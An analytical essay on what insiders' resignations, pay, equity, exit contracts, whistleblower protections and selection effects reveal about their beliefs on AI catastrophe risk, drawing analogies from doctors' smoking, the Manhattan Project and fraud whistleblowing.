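In 1951 doctors smoked nearly as much as other men. Five years later they smoked about a third less, and by 1971 almost two-thirds less. The deaths of heavy smokers explain little of the change, because the doctors who answered the last questionnaire had cut down from an average of 8.7 cigarettes a day in 1951 to 3.6 in 1971. Doctors who knew they were in a study of smoking may have cut down more than their colleagues, or admitted to less, but these effects can't easily explain such a large fall.

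American doctors also began giving up smoking before the US Surgeon General declared it a health hazard in January 1964. *The historical decline of tobacco smoking among United States physicians* (Smith, 2008) cites a medical journal that had reported a substantial decline among physicians in 1962. Smith reviewed 57 studies and found that the share of American physicians who smoked fell from around 40% in the 1960s to less than 10% by the 1980s. A patient who noticed in 1962 that their doctor had quit had useful information about the risk before the government announced it.

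Doctors had a strong personal reason to act on what they knew, because those who gave up cigarettes benefited whatever anyone else did. Cancer Research UK's *50-year tobacco study shows smokers lose a decade of life* (2004) reports that the British study eventually found that smokers died ten years younger on average than non-smokers, and that stopping at 50 halved the risk while stopping at 30 avoided nearly all of it. Doctors in Rhode Island seem to have benefited from quitting. CDC's *Smoking-Related Mortality Decline among Physicians* reports that their smoking fell by 73% between 1963 and 1983. Their death rate from smoking-related cancers before the age of 65 fell by 38% from one decade to the next, compared with 3% for other men, though the figures rest on few deaths.

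Prosperous people generally quit smoking, so doctors may have quit because they were well paid and educated rather than because they had special knowledge. Data on nurses suggest that both mattered. *Trends in cigarette smoking among US physicians and nurses* reports, from national health surveys, that between the mid-1970s and 1990–91 smoking fell from 18.8% to 3.3% among physicians, from 31.7% to 18.3% among registered nurses, and from 37.1% to 27.2% among licensed practical nurses, who have the least training. The groups differed in medical education, but also in income and probably in their friends' habits, and these figures can't separate those influences.

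Many doctors kept smoking years after the danger became common knowledge. In 1981, surveys found that 55% of Dutch physicians smoked, compared with 15% in New Zealand. *Smoking Prevalence among Physicians*, which pools studies from around the world, estimates that 16% of physicians still smoked after 2015. Those doctors presumably didn't think cigarettes were harmless. They were addicted, or enjoyed smoking enough to accept the risk. Their smoking was therefore poor evidence that cigarettes were safe, even though other doctors' quitting was good evidence that they were dangerous.

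Tobacco companies understood that the public took its cue from doctors, and for years they ran advertisements that used physicians to reassure smokers. Smith notes that by the mid-1950s the industry's strategists had decided that doctors were no longer credible in this role, and doctors began to disappear from the commercials. Sellers have a reason to stage an expert's behavior once they know outsiders are watching it. Doctors' private habits, which showed up only in surveys, were harder to manipulate.

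### Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project, the American program to build an atomic bomb, in early 1944. He thought the Allies needed a bomb to deter Hitler from using one. That March he was shocked to hear General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. When it became clear late that year that Germany had given up its own attempt, Rotblat asked to leave. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In the obituary *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

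Many of the people who stayed shared at least some of his concern. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an essay he published 40 years later, Rotblat recalled why colleagues who had also joined because of Germany did not quit. The most common reason was curiosity about whether their calculations would prove correct. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed with him that the work should stop but feared for their careers. He thought most scientists on the project were not troubled by moral scruples, though this is only his impression of a group of thousands.

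Some scientists who stayed on the Manhattan Project objected in other ways. Leo Szilard's warnings about a German bomb had helped start the project, but in July 1945 he and 69 colleagues at its Chicago laboratory petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused publicly stated terms of surrender. Someone who counted only resignations would have found one worried scientist, while including the petition's signers brings the total to more than 70.

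Rotblat's own conduct would have misled the same observer for most of 1944. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he said he realized as soon as he arrived that Germany was unlikely to manage such an enormous industrial effort. He couldn't rule out a shortcut, so he kept working for most of the year, though he was "very unhappy". His doubts grew gradually, but his visible behavior didn't change until the day he asked to leave.

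Outsiders also couldn't learn anything from his resignation when it happened. Security officers produced a dossier accusing him of planning to pass secrets to the Soviets. He refuted it, but their chief still insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife, who was trapped in Poland.

His motives may also have been less simple than he later suggested. In *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, Brown (2025) writes that the circumstances of his departure were "far more complicated" than the essay suggests, though no less noble. James Chadwick, who led the British scientists on the project, thought British physics would clearly benefit from having Rotblat back in Liverpool, which badly needed his experience with particle accelerators. An employee who leaves on principle may also have a good job to go to, and may find it hard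 to say, even 40 years later, how much that influenced the decision.

Whatever his motives, resigning did not make Rotblat any safer. He couldn't stop the bomb, and if it led to a nuclear war he would be in as much danger in Liverpool as in New Mexico. He and the colleagues who stayed had broadly the same information about the weapon, but they differed over what it was for and whether they were willing to help build it.

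### Danger pay

Economists have a lot of evidence on people who accept danger for money. If two jobs differ only in that one is more likely to kill the worker, the employer should have to pay more to fill the more dangerous one. *Compensating Differentials for Occupational Health and Safety Risks* (Kniesner and Viscusi, 2022) describes this wage premium as the most enduring measure of how people make decisions about their own safety.

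For example, suppose miners accept an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death each year in return for $1,000 more in pay. Ten thousand of them together receive an extra $10 million, and on average one more of them dies. Economists say these miners value a statistical life at $10 million. An outsider who trusts that figure can use it to infer how dangerous other workers think their jobs are. If workers in a new industry insist on an extra $5,000 a year, and nothing else about the job is unpleasant, they apparently believe it has a 1-in-2,000 chance of killing them each year.

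Wage premiums for danger are hard to measure. Dangerous jobs often pay badly, because people with valuable skills tend to use some of their earning power to get safe and comfortable work. A researcher therefore has to compare workers of equal ability, but employers know much more about ability than any data set contains. The economist Peter Dorman has argued since the 1990s that much of the supposed compensation for danger is a myth. *Risk without reward* (2023), which discusses an update of his work, reports that every economist who reviewed it thought he had the error backward, and that the missing information about productivity makes studies understate the premium. Both sides accept that the data leave out something important, so a wage premium is at best a rough guide to what workers believe about the danger.

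Even a perfect measure of danger pay would not show how much insiders fear extinction. Imagine a researcher at a frontier AI company who thinks AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone this year. By the miners' standard, a job that exposed someone to that risk should pay an extra $100,000. But a piano teacher faces the same risk without extra pay. Quitting to teach piano wouldn't make the researcher safer, so the company doesn't have to pay extra for the danger. AI researchers do earn a great deal, but companies competing for scarce skills would pay them well even if nobody was afraid.

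### Getting used to a dangerous job

Workers may also stop seeing the danger. In 1982 George Akerlof and William Dickens published a model based on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a belief that clashes with one's choices. According to a summary by FEE, an American free-market foundation, workers take hazardous jobs for the better pay, then persuade themselves that the jobs are safe, and so don't buy safety equipment.

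A simplified example shows why a sensible person might do this. A worker faces a 1% yearly chance of an accident that would cost him $100,000, an average loss of $1,000 a year. In the first year no protection is available, and he can either live with the fear or talk himself into believing the chance is only 0.1%. In the second year a $400 device that would prevent the accident goes on sale. If he still believes the true figure, he buys it and is $600 better off on average. If he has talked himself into the lower figure, he expects it to save him only $100, so he doesn't buy it. The false belief then costs him $600 on average, but he still comes out ahead if the year without fear was worth more than that to him.

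The model is a reason for outsiders to give less weight to the calm of people who have done a dangerous job for a long time. Outsiders could learn more from someone who has just been offered the job or has turned it down.

In Akerlof and Dickens's example, a factory worker who talks himself out of his fear goes without a useful safety device. An AI researcher who fears extinction, a danger he shares with everyone else, can't buy any such device, so he loses almost nothing by talking himself out of the fear. People at a frontier AI company should therefore find it easier to stay calm than miners do, and outsiders should give their calm less weight.

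### Avoidable and shared danger

How much outsiders can learn from avoidance depends largely on what the avoider gets out of it. A doctor who gave up smoking at 30 could expect to live nearly ten years longer. Now take a 35-year-old AI researcher with 45 years left to live, who thinks that resigning would lower the chance of extinction by 0.001 percentage points. The gain in her own life expectancy is

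45 years × 0.00001 = 0.00045 years

or about four hours, however high she thinks the total risk is.

Nearly everyone would give up something pleasant for ten more years of life, so doctors who believed the evidence had a strong motive to quit smoking, and the falling number who smoked tracked what the profession believed. But nobody leaves a career to gain four hours of life. People who resign over a shared danger do it for the sake of others or because they refuse to take part, and how many resign depends mostly on conscience and on what they think they can change. Rotblat's case fits this, and so does that of Thiokol's engineers, who would not be aboard the shuttle and were in no danger themselves, but whose arguments at work showed what they believed.

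The distinction applies to AI, because some of its dangers are avoidable. A person who tests AI agents can refuse to let one into her own email or bank account, keep her medical records away from a chatbot, or stop her children from using it. If many of a company's safety testers did this while the company sold the same services to the public, outsiders would have evidence, much like the doctors' smoking habits, that the testers distrusted current models with private data or with children. Researchers could survey testers anonymously about these choices, which would make the answers harder to stage.

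Private precautions can help in disasters that spare some people. An insider who expected AI-enabled attacks on banks or power grids could keep cash and a generator at home, and a sudden rush to do so among security staff would be worth noticing. No such precaution protects against extinction, so an insider who is sure it is coming has no more reason to change their private habits than one who thinks it impossible, except to spend their money sooner.

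## How pay, vesting and exit contracts change what insiders do and say

Security officers told Joseph Rotblat to keep his reasons for leaving Los Alamos to himself. Frontier AI companies have no such authority, but they control pay and shares, and until 2024 OpenAI used that control to stop former employees from criticizing it. Money also influences insiders with ordinary contracts, because most of them own shares that would lose value if the public took certain warnings seriously. A few rewards, such as fame and funding, could instead lead an insider to exaggerate the risks.

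### OpenAI's exit agreement

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a document that included a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticize the company. According to her report, quoted by Willison (2024), even admitting that the agreement existed would violate it. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the promise, could lose all their vested shares.

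Companies often pay departing staff extra money, called severance, in return for a promise like this, and someone who turns it down is no worse off than before. OpenAI instead threatened to take away pay that departing staff had already earned. Gizmodo reports, based on documents leaked to Vox, that some of them had only a week to decide.

Sam Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares and that he hadn't known about the provision (quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*). The leaked documents suggested that he had known, since he and other senior executives had signed papers containing it. Who knew matters little to an outsider interpreting former employees' silence, because a threat can keep people quiet if they believe it, even if it is never carried out.

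Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) values the vested shares he risked at nearly $2 million. If he thought there was an even chance of losing them, his refusal had an expected cost of about $1 million. He wrote at the time that he wanted to be able to criticize the company in future but wasn't yet sure what he would say. His refusal is therefore strong evidence that he cared about his freedom to speak, but weaker evidence that he already knew something specific and alarming.

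OpenAI backed down within a week of the Vox report. On May 23 it told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, whether or not they had signed, according to NBC Los Angeles. It also dropped the non-disparagement promise from its standard exit paperwork and released people who had already made it, unless the promise was mutual, with OpenAI also agreeing not to criticize them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) describes the release as covering a majority of past employees. Senior people are the most likely to have negotiated mutual promises, so the release may not have covered some of the best-informed former insiders.

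The memo also left OpenAI in charge of who could sell shares at its tender offers, which were almost the only way for former staff to turn their shares into cash. CNBC reported in June 2024 that the company had agreed to let former employees sell on the same terms as current ones.

### Exit terms since 2024

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in July 2024 that some of its past severance agreements had also included non-disparagement clauses, though never tied to vested shares. He said Anthropic was removing them and would not enforce the old ones against anyone who raised safety concerns.

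Google DeepMind's best-known restriction on departing staff is a noncompete. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that the company barred some staff in Britain from joining a competitor for up to a year after they left, and that Google kept paying them during that time. These people may speak, but they still depend on Google for income. Outsiders could also mistake such a departure for a protest, because the researcher has no visible job to go to.

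None of these changes ended confidentiality agreements, which staff sign when they join and which still bar them from publishing company secrets after they leave. A former OpenAI researcher released from a non-disparagement agreement can now call the company reckless but may still be unable to publish the test results behind that opinion. Signatories of the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter complained that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns.

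### How shares discourage warnings

At the offer price of $83 in Anthropic's IPO, the staff's options and restricted stock units, which turn into shares as they vest, were worth $232.5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026). Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over…*, divides this among 5,300 employees and gets about $44 million each.

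That average overstates what most of them have. Option holders must pay to turn their options into shares, which takes about $5 billion off the total, and at least 400 early hires with $100 million or more each raise the average. One outside estimate is that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million. If so, $10 million is closer to the typical holding. That is still about 25 years' salary for a senior engineer on $405,000, the top of a base salary range in the company's job advertisements (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*).

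Suppose an employee with $10 million of shares is considering publishing a warning. If the warning had a 5% chance of leading to rules that cut the company's value by a fifth, the employee would expect to lose 1% of the holding, or $100,000. Even that estimate is probably too high for one person's warning. Jacob Coxon's post reached a very large audience, and investors still valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion two months later.

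The employee stands to lose more from dismissal than from a lower share price. If half the shares haven't vested and the warning brings a 10% chance of dismissal, the expected loss is $500,000, five times the loss from the lower share price. Colleagues' losses matter too, because the employee has to keep working with them. A 1% fall in the share price would cost Anthropic's staff about $2.3 billion in total, nearly all of it borne by people other than the employee who spoke up.

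Pay, vesting and exit contracts lead insiders to say less than they believe, so their silence is less reassuring than it looks. Outsiders should give extra weight to a warning that could hurt the speaker's own shares, but not to a prediction that AI will soon be astonishingly powerful, which may well raise the share price.

Shares can also change what insiders believe. People whose wealth depends on a company have a reason to go easy on arguments that its work is safe, and they may not notice that they are doing so. Some shareholders say they never think about their shares when they argue for caution at work, and that friends and colleagues bias them far more. They may be right about their colleagues, but introspection can't show that the shares have no effect, since someone whose views had shifted without their noticing would say the same.

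Anthropic's leaders appear to worry about this. The company reportedly asks job candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate admitted online to answering that they would not be happy. The question is a weak test now that candidates know about it, because the ideal answer is easy to give and some candidates spend more than $4,000 on interview coaching. Staff who hold shares also have some power over the company. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic set up to help keep it to its public mission.

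### Shares pledged to charity

Founders who pledge to give away most of their shares have less to gain personally from a higher share price, but they may still want it to rise so that they can give more. Suppose a founder has $20 billion of stock and has pledged 80% of it, as Anthropic's founders have. If the share price doubles, the founder's own money grows from $4 billion to $8 billion, which would hardly change anyone's life. The money for charity grows from $16 billion to $32 billion. A generous founder could care a great deal about that extra $16 billion, because it might pay for vaccines or safety research. That founder could therefore be as reluctant as a greedy one to believe something that would ruin the company.

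Giving up one's own shares doesn't remove this motive either. An employee who has no shares but supports the same causes as wealthier colleagues still wants those colleagues' shares to rise. The pledges of Anthropic's seven founders could total more than $100 billion, according to Fore. If a good part of that goes to AI safety, many outside researchers will also depend on Anthropic's success for their funding. These researchers are among the people the public relies on to criticize the company.

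### What a vesting date costs

A hypothetical Anthropic employee has 48,000 options to buy shares at $2.91, the average price Cameron reports for the company's staff. The options vest in equal portions over 48 months, with nothing released before the sixth month. At $83 a share, each option is worth $80.09 before tax, so each month's 1,000 options are worth about $80,000.

| Leaves after | Keeps | Forfeits | Would gain by waiting two more months |
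|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | $0 | $3.84 million | $0.48 million |
| 6 months | $0.48 million | $3.36 million | $0.16 million |
| 24 months | $1.92 million | $1.92 million | $0.16 million |
| 46 months | $3.68 million | $0.16 million | $0.16 million |

The forfeited total is the least useful figure, because most of it is payment for work that the employee will never do, and a new employer may replace it. Someone who leaves after four months for a job with a $3 million grant is only $0.84 million worse off. The last column is a better guide to urgency, because it shows what the employee could have received by waiting a little longer. By that measure, leaving at four months is three times as costly as at any of the later dates.

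Vesting delays departures and bunches them just after payment dates. A researcher who loses faith in a company in March may leave in June, and an outsider who attributes the resignation to something that happened in June will be wrong.

A rising share price makes jobs more expensive to leave even if nobody's beliefs change. An early employee who would have resigned over a 5% risk of catastrophe when their options were worth little might now resign only over a much higher risk. The effect eventually reverses for people who can sell their vested shares, since they no longer need the salary. Palazzolo raised that possibility on the day of the listing in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* If many people leave Anthropic in 2027, new wealth will be an obvious explanation, so outsiders should hesitate to attribute the departures to fear.

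### Offers, refusals and job moves

In 2025 Meta tried to catch up in AI by hiring researchers from its rivals. In June Altman said Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told his staff that such sums were meant for only a few leadership roles and weren't simply signing bonuses.

Several researchers turned down Meta's offers, at least at first, but a refusal shows only that the offer was too low at the time. According to the *New York Times*, Matt Deitke, who was 24, rejected about $125 million over four years and then accepted about $250 million. *Wired* reported that nobody at Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by former OpenAI staff, had accepted Meta's offers, one of which was worth more than $1 billion over several years. Meta disputed the details. Andrew Tulloch, one of the start-up's co-founders,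 joined Meta in October.

Dario Amodei said that many people at Anthropic had turned Meta down, some without agreeing to talk, and that he had not tried to match the offers because that would be unfair to other staff. He took the refusals as a sign of commitment to the company's mission. Staff may also have expected Anthropic's shares to do better than Meta's. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025 and about 24 times as much when it listed. Each share rose by less because new shares diluted the old ones, but some of the people who refused Meta's very large offers probably still made more money by staying.

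SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers, published retention figures the same year. About 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. These figures show that people liked working at Anthropic or liked its prospects, but moves between AI companies reveal little about catastrophic risk.

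Scarce skills can explain offers as large as Meta's without any extra pay for danger. If a company plans to spend $50 billion on computing power, someone whose ideas make it 1% more productive is worth $500 million to the company. If only a few dozen people can do this, rival companies will bid up their pay.

Evidence that people accept less pay to work on safety would be more revealing, but there is little of it. The closest evidence comes from biology. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), Scott Stern compared the job offers each researcher had received and found that employers who let researchers pursue and publish their own science offered lower wages. This suggests that researchers will give up money for work they value. Within one AI company, though, safety staff and other researchers earn similar amounts, so moving to safety may not reduce someone's pay. The clearest cases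 are people who turn down a frontier AI company to do safety research at a university, a nonprofit or a government institute. They forgo shares that could be worth millions, but outsiders seldom know who had such an offer.

### What happened to people who exposed fraud

Researchers can use accounting fraud to test whether shares keep employees quiet, because investigators eventually establish what happened. *Rank and File Employees and the Discovery of Misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) found that companies granted ordinary employees more stock options while misreporting their finances. Among the companies that misreported, those that granted more options were less likely to face whistleblower allegations.

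Managers may have used the options to buy silence, or companies short of cash may have been more likely both to pay in options and to manipulate their accounts. The second finding is harder to explain that way, and it suggests that options discourage whistleblowing whether or not anyone intends them to. AI companies, like most start-ups, had ordinary reasons to pay in shares, but their staff still face the same incentive to stay quiet.

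*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examines 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees brought 17% of them to light, more than auditors or the Securities and Exchange Commission did. In 82% of the cases where an employee's name became known, the employee reported losing their job, quitting under pressure or having their duties significantly changed.

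Money could also lead people to report wrongdoing. American law lets someone who exposes fraud against the government sue on its behalf and keep part of the money recovered. This often applies in health care because the government pays so many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% in other industries. Health care may differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that many employees elsewhere knew about frauds and decided that reporting them wasn't worth it.

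The comparison with fraud whistleblowers probably understates the pressure on AI employees to stay quiet. Investigators can eventually prove that an employee who reported fraud was right, which protects the employee's reputation even if it doesn't save their job. Someone who warns that a future model could kill everyone may never be able to prove it, and no court will award them a share of the damages.

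When an insider speaks up and then loses their job, outsiders often can't tell why. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a risky product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said her dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody could prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that this uncertainty is itself a message to everyone still at the company.

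### Rewards for exaggeration

Some insiders gain from alarming the public. A little-known researcher can become famous in a day by issuing a warning, and then attract speaking invitations, book contracts and donors. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, published *The Coming Wave*, a book about the dangers of AI and synthetic biology, in 2023 while he was running another AI company. A former insider who starts a nonprofit to study catastrophic risk depends on donors who take that risk seriously, and could lose their support by concluding that the risk is small.

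OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. Two months later he published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay that predicted superintelligence by the end of the decade and warned that companies were not ready to secure or control it. He also started an investment fund, which was managing more than $1.5 billion by 2025. The fund gave him a reason to persuade people that AI would become very powerful very soon, but much less reason to persuade them that it was dangerous, since strict regulation could hurt the companies the fund invested in.

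A former insider who wants a career in politics or policy can now find financial support on either side of the debate over AI regulation. Leading the Future, a group that opposes strict AI regulation, began in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards.

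For most insiders, these rewards are probably smaller than the rewards for silence. Only a few people can become famous for the same warning, and hardly any book earns $10 million. But the rewards for warning go to the people outsiders hear from, so these rewards could distort public warnings even if they influence very few insiders.

An outsider can check whether a person held a view before earning money from it. Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a detailed forecast of rapid AI progress, in 2021, before he joined OpenAI and long before he ran a nonprofit that forecasts AI. His later income can't have caused the views in that forecast, but it could still make him slow to change his mind. Outsiders should therefore look more carefully at forecasts he has kept than at ones he has revised against his own interest.

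### Legal protection for people who speak up

Most American whistleblower laws protect employees who report illegal conduct. These laws do little to protect a researcher who thinks a model is dangerous, because building a dangerous model is mostly legal.

California went further with SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It bars frontier AI companies from punishing certain employees who report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people within the company, and it overrides contracts that would prevent such reports. The largest companies must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But the law mainly covers staff whose job is to assess or manage safety risks, and the danger has to be catastrophic, which Sayidali and colleagues summarize as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The law would probably not have protected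 Coxon, who worked on pretraining and raised his concerns on X.

The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act has a lower threshold for protection. According to Sayidali and colleagues, it would protect employees who warn of a "substantial and specific" threat to national security or to people's health or safety, even if nobody had broken a law. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back and receive double their lost pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025, and 22 groups wrote in support, his office reports. It was still in committee in June 2026, when Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. That version would also cover contractors.

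A narrower proposal followed in October. *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026), from Jan Schakowsky's office, describes a House bill to protect people who disclose wrongdoing at companies the Federal Trade Commission regulates. The bill could help someone who knew an AI company was deceiving its customers, but it might not help someone who feared that a model was dangerous if the company had described it honestly.

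A 2019 EU directive protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws, and under the AI Act it was due to cover breaches of that Act from August 2, 2026. The EU's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025. Unlike SB 53, the directive can protect someone who goes public, for example when the danger is imminent or the authorities have failed to act. But it does little for most people who build frontier models, because they work mainly in California and London.

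### What silence means when speaking is safer

Better legal protection changes what outsiders can learn from insiders' silence. Suppose 20 employees would notice if a company's monitoring of its models were failing dangerously, and an outsider initially puts the chance of this at 50%. Without protection, each employee has a 2% chance of reporting a problem if the monitoring is failing and a 0.5% chance if it is sound. With protection, those chances rise to 15% and 2%, because people who are mistaken or have a grudge also find it easier to report. If the employees decide independently, Bayes' rule gives these results.

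| | Chance the monitoring is failing if nobody reports | Chance if at least one person reports |
|---|---|---|
| Without protection | 42% | 78% |
| With protection | 5% | 74% |

When insiders can speak more safely, their silence goes from almost meaningless to very reassuring, while a report becomes slightly weaker evidence because it takes less courage to make. OpenAI's old exit agreement had the opposite effect. It made former employees' silence nearly meaningless, and because they couldn't mention the agreement, outsiders had no way of knowing that they should ignore that silence.

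The improvement depends on outsiders finding out whether anyone has reported. An employee who would once have posted on X may now write confidentially to the attorney general, so public warnings could become rarer even if just as many insiders were worried. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring the attorney general to publish anonymized summaries of employees' reports every year from 2027. A summary with no reports will be reassuring only to the extent that employees knew about the channel and trusted it.

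## Who joins, who leaves and who gets heard

Even if every insider could speak freely, outsiders would still hear from an unrepresentative sample of the people who understand AI. Some of those people never apply to a frontier AI company, others leave, and most who join or leave say nothing in public. This selection can make insiders seem more worried or less worried than people who understand AI are in general.

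### Who takes the job

People who think building frontier AI is indefensible don't apply for jobs doing it, which lowers the average level of concern among staff. People who consider superintelligence a fantasy may not apply either, which raises the average. A company known for safety also attracts worried people who hope to help, as Anthropic attracted Joe Carlsmith.

A hypothetical example shows how large these effects can be. Suppose 1,000 researchers could do the work. Of these, 100 put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 40%, 600 put it at 5% and 300 put it at 1%, for an average of 7.3%. Half of the 100 most worried refuse to work at any frontier AI company, and the other half would work only at one that emphasizes safety. Company A doesn't emphasize safety and hires at random from the remaining 900, so its staff put the risk at 3.7% on average. Company B hires the 50 willing worried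 researchers and 100 of the others, and its average is 15.8%. The difference comes entirely from who joined each company, because nobody at either has learned anything since being hired, but an outsider might conclude that B's staff had seen something frightening at work.

Real companies also differ in how many of their staff sign. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces figures from Andrew Trask, who compared early signatures on the July 2026 "Pacing the Frontier" letter with each company's staff count on LinkedIn. About 9.8% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff. Differences in who the companies recruit probably explain part of this gap. Signing was also unusually safe at Anthropic, where the chief executive and several co-founders had signed. The gap is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's staff have seen anything worse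 than Google's AI staff have.

### What researchers elsewhere think

Surveys of AI researchers who mostly work outside frontier AI companies offer a comparison. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. The researchers wrote to everyone they could reach, and 2,778 people, or 15%, responded. Each respondent got one of three questions, chosen at random, about the chance of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

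| Possible cause in the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the second figure should be no higher than the first. Its median was twice as high, probably because the question brought a particular danger to mind. The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of answers to the first question ran from 0% to 70%.

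Kauk was still using the 2023 survey answers as his benchmark in November 2026, though they may be badly out of date. Researchers' combined forecast of when machines would have an even chance of beating people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. When Grace and colleagues asked about automating every occupation, which is nearly the same thing, researchers gave a date almost 70 years later.

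Alarmed researchers may also have been more likely to respond. Suppose 45% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, which is about what the survey found. If such people were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, their true share would be only 29%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey gives several reasons to doubt a bias of that size. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk, AI Impacts paid people to take part, and about 95% of those who started reached the end. Respondents who had hardly thought about the social effects of very advanced AI also gave a median of 5%. These reasons are convincing for the median but less so for the mean, which depends heavily on the most worried respondents, and AI Impacts concedes that safety researchers were probably more eager to answer.

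A University College London survey gives a very different impression. It asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only about 3% named existential risk, while 11% named malicious use, 9% misinformation and 4% aligning or controlling AI. But someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of extinction can still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. The survey also had a response rate of only 4%, according to AI Impacts.

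Neither survey found much difference between researchers in industry and academia. Existential risk was the main worry of about 3% of each group, and AI Impacts found a median estimate of at least 5% in both. This suggests that commercial work doesn't in itself make researchers much more or less worried, though most people in industry don't work on frontier models.

How researchers find their respondents can affect the results even more than how they word the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of an audience at Harvard, taken before the event. On a question adapted from the first one in the table, the audience's median answer was around 50%, ten times that of the AI researchers. People who choose to attend an event about extinction are probably more worried than average to begin with, though the two groups also differed in other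 ways and the Harvard survey came more than two years later.

Surveys of insiders are rare. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* describes one from May 2021 that went to staff at OpenAI and DeepMind, people who had recently left OpenAI, and several research groups. It reached about 117 people, and 44 responded. All of them worked on long-term AI issues, so the survey couldn't show what an ordinary engineer thought.

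### When the most worried leave first

Concern inside a company can also fall without anyone changing their mind. Suppose ten employees put the chance of a catastrophe at 1%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 5%, 8%, 15%, 25% and 35%. Their average is 10% and their median is 5%. If the three most worried resign, the average falls to 3.6% and the median to 3%. Someone who surveyed the company before and after might report that employees' concern had fallen by almost two-thirds, though the technology is as dangerous as before. If the three least worried had left instead, the average would have risen to 13.7%.

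Yudkowsky, in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (2007), named this effect after a technique for cooling gases. The fastest atoms escape from a trap, which leaves the remaining atoms with less energy on average and so makes the gas colder. Yudkowsky used this to explain why some cults become more fanatical after a prophecy fails. The members who doubt the prophecy leave first, and they had been moderating the others.

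In the second step of his argument, the people who remain influence one another. The employee at 8% was slightly less worried than average before the three resignations, but afterward she is the most worried person in the group. If she then moves halfway toward the group's average, including her own estimate, she ends up at 5.8%. With all ten present, she would have gone up to 9%. Daniel Kokotajlo described something similar at OpenAI. He told Goldman that the majority's opinions and people's incentives shape which views seem reasonable at a company, and he warned those who remained about groupthink.

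Yudkowsky's evidence is anecdotal. He cites a flying-saucer cult, a split among the followers of Ayn Rand and a mailing list that drifted left after its libertarians gave up on it. The first step follows arithmetically if the people who leave hold unusual views, but whether they do, and whether those who stay then change their views, will vary by group.

Some of the concern that AI companies lose when safety staff leave has moved to other AI companies. Goldman listed eight people who had left OpenAI's safety staff by August 2024. Two of them, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Todor Markov, signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter as Anthropic employees, and a third, John Schulman, signed as chief scientist of Thinking Machines. An outsider who followed only OpenAI would have seen concern fall and missed these moves.

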